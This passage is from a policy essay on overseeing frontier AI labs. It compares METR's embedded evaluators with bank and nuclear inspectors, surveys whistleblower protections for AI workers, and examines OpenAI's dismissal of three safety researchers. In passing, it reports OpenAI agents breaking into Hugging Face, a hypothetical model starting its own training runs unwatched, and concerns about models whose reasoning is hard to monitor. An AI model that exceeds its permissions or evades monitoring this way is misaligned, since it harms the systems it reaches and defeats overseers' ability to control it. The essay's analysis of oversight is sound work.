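Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In September 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. In one, Silva described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The terms appeared to require Goldman to seek the New York Fed's view first. The examiners had the access and legal authority to ask whatever they liked, and they discussed how firmly to press the point, but at the meeting they raised it only briefly and politely.

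The New York Fed said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, and that it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and pointed out that Segarra had unsuccessfully applied to work there. William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, told a Senate hearing that a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer.

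Segarra sued in 2013 under a law that protects employees of banks and bank regulators who report possible violations of a law or regulation. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014, holding that the supervisory guidance she relied on was only advisory. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided whether Goldman's policy was adequate or whether her managers had been too deferential.

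The recordings alone are limited evidence, because Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose the excerpts. But they fit the findings of an earlier study. In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. He found that examiners were too deferential to banks and afraid to contradict their bosses. One person he interviewed reported seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

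Some of this deference has a practical cause. An examiner has the right to demand a document, but she will usually get it faster, with a useful explanation, if the bank's staff like her. Embedded evaluators depend on goodwill even more, because they have no legal power to use if they lose it. Segarra's case also shows that an overseer's own managers can block information. An examiner, or an employee of an evaluator such as METR, needs a way to record her disagreement and take it above her manager.

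### Are Anthropic's embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

According to Infobae, Anthropic compared its agreement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they harm the public. The comparison is reasonable for where people sit and what they can read, but much weaker for their powers.

| | Nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
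|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Regulation makes it equal to employees' | Statute covers all the bank's affairs | Close to employees', by agreement |
| Contact with staff | Direct; law protects workers who report | Direct, under oath if necessary | Direct; Anthropic encourages staff to share |
| Publication | Regulator publishes most inspection reports | Regulator keeps most findings secret | METR publishes; Anthropic may redact |
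| Funding | Mostly compulsory fees from operators | Compulsory fees or the Federal Reserve's income | Donations, plus model access and usage credits from developers |
| Sanctions | Fines, shutdown orders, loss of licence | Fines, limits on business, bans on individuals | Public criticism |

Anthropic's terms are closest to the nuclear rule, because both use an ordinary employee's access as the standard. But nuclear inspectors use the government's communication equipment in a private office, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR's researchers have laptops issued by Anthropic. Company laptops help protect Anthropic's secrets. They could also make it easier for the company to see whom the evaluators contact, which would worry an employee who wanted to speak to them privately.

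Nuclear operators and many banks pay for their own regulation, but they can't refuse to pay or move their money to a more lenient inspector. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so Anthropic can't pressure it by threatening to withhold fees. Anthropic can still withdraw the access METR needs for its work, and no US law would prevent that.

METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, since it can tell the public what it thinks. An examiner who discovers that a bank is taking reckless risks usually can't warn its customers. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain information, whereas a bank supervisor decides for itself what to keep secret.

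Regulators and AI overseers differ most in what they can do after they find a problem. The Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing from 2018 to 2025 because of failures in its management and controls. METR can't stop Anthropic from training a model. It can criticise the company publicly, which may influence investors and legislators, but Anthropic is free to ignore METR's advice.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, made a different objection in comments to Global Security Mag: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks get rotating teams of examiners who build on decades of earlier examinations. He expected METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, especially because they must also design their own tests. Krell still preferred the arrangement to none, and suggested judging it by whether Anthropic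 adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

He is probably right that six people will leave much of the company unexamined, but the number of inspectors alone is a poor measure of oversight. A nuclear plant may have only two resident inspectors, who check a sample of the work against detailed standards and can call in specialists. METR's team has no comparable standards, so more evaluators could read more material but would not necessarily be better able to decide what counts as safe.

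A law could supply some of what the agreement lacks. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Such a law would make it harder for a developer to end outside evaluation altogether after a critical report. But if developers can choose their evaluators, they could still replace a strict one with a more lenient one, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

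## When may an AI company's employee go straight to a regulator or legislator?

A worker at a nuclear plant can take a safety concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and federal law forbids her employer from punishing her for it. Employees of AI developers have no equivalent federal right. Their protection depends on where they work, what their job is, whom they tell and, in most places, whether the employer has broken a law. That last condition excludes many safety concerns, because few laws yet govern what a developer may do with a dangerous model.

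### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The exit papers said anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox reported the terms, chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former staff from the promise.

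OpenAI changed its terms because of press coverage, and the law gave Kokotajlo little help. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

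The signatories wanted developers to stop banning criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that trade secrets needed protection, but wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

### What the SEC's rule covers

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported on a letter in which anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

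The complaint concerned SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, which bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015 against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced, but KBR still paid $130,000 to settle and changed the statement. A company therefore breaks the rule just by requiring employees to get permission before they report a possible securities violation to the SEC.

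The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff waive their whistleblower rewards.

But Rule 21F-17 protects only contact with the SEC about securities law. If a developer tells investors that it tested a model for biological risks when it did not, an engineer can report this to the SEC. But a developer that honestly warns investors that its safeguards may fail has probably not misled them, however dangerous the model is.

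Staff at listed companies have somewhat broader rights. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects them if they report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a federal agency or to Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. The Act covers a safety concern only if it involves suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

### State law in California and New York

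California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects only "covered employees", the staff whose jobs concern the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes safety researchers, but probably not an engineer who maintains the company's databases and comes across an alarming test result.

Under SB 53, covered employees may report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. Employees may also report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken SB 53's rules, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. In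 that case, they don't have to show that anyone is in danger.

Covered employees can tell the state attorney general, "a federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. The list does not include state legislators, outside evaluators or journalists.

Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and every quarter they must show reports and responses to officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Anonymity has limits, because if only five people saw a test result, their manager can guess who complained.

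Other employees in California can use the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who tell government agencies about suspected legal violations. It generally does not protect reports of public dangers that don't involve a suspected violation.

New York's general whistleblower law is better for AI workers in one important respect, because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if the employer has done nothing illegal. It covers former employees and many individual contractors, and the permitted recipients include regulators, members of Congress, state legislators and their staff. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, except in cases such as imminent danger. So although the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, New York's AI workers have more freedom to approach a legislator than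 California's safety researchers do.

### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 it opened an encrypted tool through which people who work for or with a model's developer can report breaches anonymously. Officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, subcontractors' staff and former workers who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They may go to the authorities without first telling the company. They may go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if the authorities take no appropriate action, normally within three months.

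The directive covers breaches of law and conduct that defeats the law's purpose, so it does not cover a danger alone. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that ignores a serious danger may be breaking EU law even if it breaks no US law.

Location is a bigger problem, because EU countries apply the directive through their own laws and courts. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if her American employer dismisses her for it, she may struggle to use European employment law against the company.

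### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025), House members introduced a version the same day. Grassley was concerned that severance and nondisclosure agreements deter staff from talking to the government, including Congress, according to his office's *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*.

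The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would cover reports of security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, violations of federal law connected with AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

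The last category is the bill's most important addition to federal law because it covers lawful conduct. But the worker must reasonably believe both that there is a danger and that the company has not responded appropriately to it. A company could answer that it had investigated and judged the risk acceptable, so a court would have to decide what an appropriate response was.

Employees could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and congressional committees, as well as to managers and colleagues with authority to act. Companies could not require employees to waive these rights or to take disputes to private arbitration first.

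A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. She would have to complain to the department first, under a procedure the bill borrows from an aviation whistleblower law with a 90-day deadline. An employee who relied on the six years could miss that deadline and lose her claim.

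The remedy might also fail to cover equity that AI staff have already earned, which they have most reason to fear losing. Kokotajlo risked losing his, and doubling someone's lost salary would not replace it. The bill does not mention equity, though it allows "any other appropriate remedy", which could include it.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote. Any single senator can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in its account of a different bill. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. The bill falls under the Senate's health and labour committee, whose chairman had received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Grassley's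 office.

Grassley's bill has two other possible routes into law. One is an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed the amendment in June, with nearly identical protections. Negotiators were still working on the final version of the defence bill in the autumn, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, though Grassley's original text already covers them.

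The other route could take away some of the protection Californians have. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that a House draft released in June included whistleblower protections but would override state laws on model development for three years. Its sponsors later divided it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one sponsor's office said the package would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If federal control extended to the employee provisions of California's SB 53, a weak federal replacement could leave safety researchers worse off.

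| Rule | Who has protection | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | The SEC only | SEC can penalise the company |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general and federal authorities; Congress unclear; not evaluators or press | Court orders, legal fees |
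| New York labour law | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Regulators and legislators; not private evaluators or press | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalties |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, former workers | Breaches of the AI Act | Regulators; anyone else, including press, only if conditions for going public apply | Compensation and other relief under national law |
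| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Security lapses; breaches of federal law; failure to address a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress; not private evaluators or press | Reinstatement, double lost pay, compensation |

### Three invented employees

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco learns that her company lets an unreleased model start its own training runs overnight with nobody watching. No US law forbids this. Her managers have heard her objections and done nothing, so she tells a US senator.

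She is a covered employee under SB 53, but she would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the practice created a catastrophic risk. She would also have to persuade a court that a senator is "a federal authority", which the law does not define. SB 53 would not protect her if she told a California legislator instead. Under Grassley's bill, she could go to any member of Congress and would have to show a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger, which need not be catastrophic. If she worked in New York, she would probably already be protected, because she told her managers first.

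Suppose a contractor who tests models for a Californian developer believes the company has sent the state a false summary of its risk assessments, and he tells the attorney general. SB 53 is meant to encourage such reports, but it protects employees. California presumes that many workers are employees unless the company can prove otherwise, so he might successfully argue that he is an employee, though perhaps only after losing his contract.

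The federal bill would cover him as a contractor but might not cover his report. A false filing under state law is not a breach of federal law, so he would need to connect it to a danger that the company had failed to address. The bill also defines an employer as someone who receives the worker's work and pays him for it, so if a staffing agency pays him, the developer could argue that it is not his employer. Congress could fix this by extending the ban on retaliation to any company that uses the worker's labour.

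The third employee is an engineer who tells METR that her company switched off a monitoring system during an evaluation. None of the five rules in the table protects a private conversation between an employee and a nonprofit evaluator, even one that may understand the problem better than any government office. If her company has permitted staff to speak to METR, as Anthropic has, she depends on the terms of that permission and on how the company interprets them. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 disagreed with the company about how to interpret such terms, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

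An employee might be better protected if she reports to a government evaluator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, so it is plausibly "a federal authority" under SB 53. But Grassley's bill protects reports to regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and may not cover the center because it is not a regulator. Legislators who want staff to be able to report to evaluators should name evaluators as recipients in the law, perhaps by letting a public body approve those that can keep secrets.

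### Who receives reports inside the company?

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and also has an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, set up a more specialised channel. Under the October 2024 version, staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it, and complaints about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. In July 2024, the company acknowledged that some of its earlier severance agreements had contained such clauses.

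An officer who knows the framework can probably judge a technical complaint faster than a general hotline's staff. But he helped decide how to apply the framework, so a complaint may be partly about his judgement. Letting employees complain to the board helps if some directors understand the technology without relying on that officer to explain it.

Stock-exchange rules and securities law already require the independent directors on a listed company's audit committee to have a procedure for anonymous complaints about accounting. Google's parent, Meta and now Anthropic all have this duty, but it doesn't cover model safety. A developer could have serious safety complaints go to its independent directors in the same way.

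Even the best of these channels ends inside the company. The Right to Warn signatories wanted one anonymous report to reach the board, a regulator and an independent organisation, so that managers could not suppress it. A company can set up such a channel voluntarily, but it can also withdraw it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October 2026 to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. With no federal law requiring that protection, they had to rely on his agreement.

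### Objections to wider protection

Wider protection for whistleblowers could expose trade secrets. The risk is greater when employees go to Congress than when they go to a regulator, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a senator could read a company's secrets aloud on the Senate floor.

US law already accepts some of this risk. Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law, so an employee could be protected by a new whistleblower statute and still face a trade-secret claim. Congress should extend the immunity to the disclosures that such a statute protects. It could also let employees describe the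 danger to a legislator but require them to send code and technical details only to an agency equipped to protect them.

Some reports will be wrong, but the employees who make them could still be protected. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that a worker would need only to act in good faith, without proving that anyone broke the law. The bill's text is a little stricter because it requires a reasonable belief. Courts applying similar laws usually ask whether someone with the same training and facts could have reached the same conclusion. A researcher would probably keep her protection if she misread an ambiguous result, but she might lose it if she ignored obvious evidence against her claim.

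"Substantial and specific danger" is also vague, though federal employment law has used the phrase for decades. In the case of Teresa Chambers, a US Park Police chief who lost her job after warning publicly about staff shortages, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A report that a current model can help an attacker break into hospital computer systems could meet that test. A general fear of what models may do in ten years probably would not, even if the researcher turned out to be right.

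An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might also make a report to protect herself. Under the aviation procedure that Grassley's bill borrows, she would have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company could then win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This standard favours employees, and some companies will keep a poor employee longer to avoid a lawsuit. But the company holds the personnel files and controls the timing of the dismissal, so a lighter burden would let it defeat many honest claims too. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill also offers no reward for reporting, which removes one motive for making a false report.

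A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A strong whistleblower law would give her a hearing before someone who could demand the company's records, though it could not establish in advance which account was true.

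Companies may reasonably want a chance to fix a problem before a regulator hears of it. New York gives them that chance by requiring workers to try the employer first, with exceptions for those who cannot safely wait. Legislatures should be careful about copying this rule for AI, because an employee who reports internally first identifies herself, or narrows the list of suspects, and gives managers time to restrict her access to the evidence. Letting staff go to the regulator first, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, also gives companies a reason to run an internal system that staff trust.

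## What does OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers show?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at about the start of October 2026, even though Korbak had permission to talk to an outside evaluator. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. They deny it and say the company used a pretext. The public evidence can't settle whether OpenAI retaliated, but the facts both sides accept show how a company can permit contact with an overseer and decide afterwards what that permission covered.

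### From a safety proposal to a leak inquiry

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read models' chains of thought. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI and several of its rivals. The following summer, staff at AI companies began discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal that companies not build such models. Balesni posted a link to the draft in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

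By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, has the fullest account of what followed. Balesni told the Journal that he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He says he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. OpenAI's public reply to the researchers does not mention this permission, so outsiders can't tell what it covered.

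OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the scope of the work caused friction. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says he exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI says it had not approved.

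Greenblatt therefore had two legitimate reasons to talk to OpenAI's staff: the logs and the monitoring proposal. Both subjects were closely related to the design of OpenAI's models, one of the company's most valuable secrets.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. Its security team questioned Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving the site any confidential information.

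The security officers found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three people for mishandling sensitive information, but did not name them. The three sent a letter to the company's safety committees. On 7 October a research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and the three published the letter the next day.

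OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also said it remained very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct without linking the dismissals to METR.

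The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Wang's account of what the company told her differs from the other two.

| Researcher | Reason he or she reports | Answer to it | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; unsanctioned channels; disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the sole reason |
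| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations; disappearing messages | He had permission, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI had good reason to investigate. A rival could learn a lot from a description of a new model design, and a company may reasonably want a record of what its staff tell the people investigating a serious security failure. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of criticism, which suggests that it was not trying to punish dissent. thezvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

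However, OpenAI's statement does not accuse any of the three of being a source for the article that prompted the inquiry. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny this in their published letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Their claim about the article's effect is plausible but doesn't prove much, since someone who opposed the new designs might also have expected publicity to help. Korbak told the Journal that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, but they may also leave both sides unable to show what the messages contained.

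Wang's case is harder to connect with outside evaluators, because the reason she reports for her dismissal involves no contact with one. According to the letter, her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. She says she opened one sensitive email by accident in September, told the executive within minutes and asked OpenAI again to remove her access. But OpenAI had told her she accessed the account repeatedly. The company's email logs might show how many messages she opened and why OpenAI thought it mattered, but no outsider has seen them.

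All three believe OpenAI really dismissed them because of their safety work. Korbak had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press (2026). The timing fits their account, but it also fits OpenAI's, because the leak inquiry happened at the same time.

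OpenAI may have honest reasons for saying so little. It can't describe a leaked secret without revealing more of it, and a detailed accusation could harm its former employees or lead to a lawsuit. The company's last dispute of this kind may also have made it cautious. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written a memo warning the board about poor security. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* recounts that the main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him he would have received just a warning if he had not written the memo. thezvi thinks giving him such an explicit reason made the company look worse.

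The two cases are similar, since both involve critics of the company and information shared with outside researchers. But both accounts of OpenAI's motives come from the people it dismissed, and nobody outside the company knows how many other employees have shared drafts with outsiders and kept their jobs.

### Permission without clear limits

Permission to talk to an evaluator may not specify which people there it covers, which subjects they can discuss, whether staff may use their own phones, or whether someone needs to keep a record. OpenAI answered the first question for Korbak when it made him METR's contact. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were clear.

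Both statements could be true, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no rule for the difficult cases that come up in an investigation. Suppose an investigator asks why a group of agents began to behave differently in June, and the reason is that OpenAI had changed how it trained them. The contact's job is to help the investigator understand the incident, but the general rule requires him to keep training methods secret. If he refuses to answer, he weakens the investigation, and if he answers, he breaks the rule. He can ask a manager, but METR's team spent only six days on site in total, so he could not do that for every question.

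The employer can judge his choice later, when its priorities may have changed. A quick answer on Signal that could look like helpful cooperation in August could look like evidence in late September, when OpenAI was hunting for a leak. This could happen even if the company acted in good faith. But if it did want to remove a critic, unclear rules would make that easier, because almost anyone who did the job well would have done something it could call a violation.

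How much this matters in Korbak's case depends on what he wrote. If he sent Greenblatt details of Astra's design, vague rules about contact are a poor excuse, because he didn't need a policy to know that the design was secret. If he discussed only meetings and the agents' logs, and committed no other violation, OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR largely over his choice of app. METR and Greenblatt know what they received, but METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may be respecting confidentiality, but it also has a reason to avoid the argument, because it needs OpenAI's permission to do its work.

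Koch and two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, draw a simpler conclusion in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. They reach this conclusion too quickly, because a promise to share some information does not let staff share everything. But they are right that an evaluator can't rely on access if the people who provide it don't know what they may say.

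The term "whistleblower" also fits the three researchers awkwardly. A whistleblower usually discloses something her employer wants to keep private, while these researchers say they disclosed nothing confidential and dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs. They could still have a retaliation complaint over concerns they raised inside the company. But Korbak had to rely mainly on OpenAI's permission for his talks with METR, and OpenAI both set the terms of that permission and decided whether he had kept to them.

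### Are OpenAI's staff afraid to talk?

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and the letter contains a similar claim. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, replied that lively debates about safety happen every day and that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations.

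Current employees could settle the question, but thezvi noticed that they had not commented on the dispute. They may be frightened, know facts that make them side with the company, or not want to discuss their colleagues in public. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff would be much better evidence than their silence, as would a count of how often staff spoke to evaluators before and after October.

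Even without such data, there is reason to expect some effect. Staff who believe OpenAI's account still don't know what the three did, so they can't be sure of avoiding it. Their safest response is to talk to outsiders less. In this way, a developer can end up with something close to a single official channel without announcing one.

The second reason is that investigators examined personal phones. An employee who has contacted a regulator or a journalist on her own phone may have to show those messages to her employer's investigators or attract suspicion by refusing. Even if the investigators were looking only for a leak about model design, they could also have found a protected disclosure.

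### What Congress and California did

On 29 October, Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes their 11 sets of questions, which they wanted answered by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

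The lawmakers had already found gaps in what the company told them. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings on 31 August, when it answered Casar's earlier questions about the incidents.

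A letter from individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer. Casar (2026) had told Altman on 2 September that the August reply was "insufficient" and that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. His position will be stronger after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and gain the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the findings of the leak inquiry and the policies OpenAI says the three researchers broke, and ask Korbak to testify.

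California may learn more through the courts. Its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the company's testing practices, and OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Those claims are not about the dismissals, but the state may well want to know what OpenAI's safety staff told their managers, and a court can order the company to hand over relevant records.

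### New rules for talking to assessors

The researchers had asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that it would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but it instead announced agreements with METR and three other assessors (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in the same week as California's suit.

The agreements make some of the rules clearer, mostly by restricting contact. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which staff the team may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack. Korbak had used Slack,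 among other channels, to communicate with Greenblatt.

Apollo's terms directly address informal conversations. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the discussion becomes substantive. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

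OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Written terms protect staff from some of the uncertainty Korbak faced, because an approved researcher has better evidence that the company wanted her to talk. An employee who is not on the list has no such protection, and she can't tell Apollo anything substantive about her managers unless OpenAI knows she is talking.

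## Who decides what outside evaluators may see and publish?

Evaluators who work inside OpenAI or Anthropic generally draw their own conclusions, but the developer decides how much evidence they can see and how much of it they can publish. METR worked under four different sets of terms between February and November 2026.

| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Hugging Face inquiry, with Redwood (August) | Anthropic's top tier (October) | Assessment of Anthropic's research speed (November) |
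|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Four developers' strongest internal models, plus private data | Transcripts of OpenAI's agents, over six days on site | Close to an employee's | Internal data and benchmark scores |
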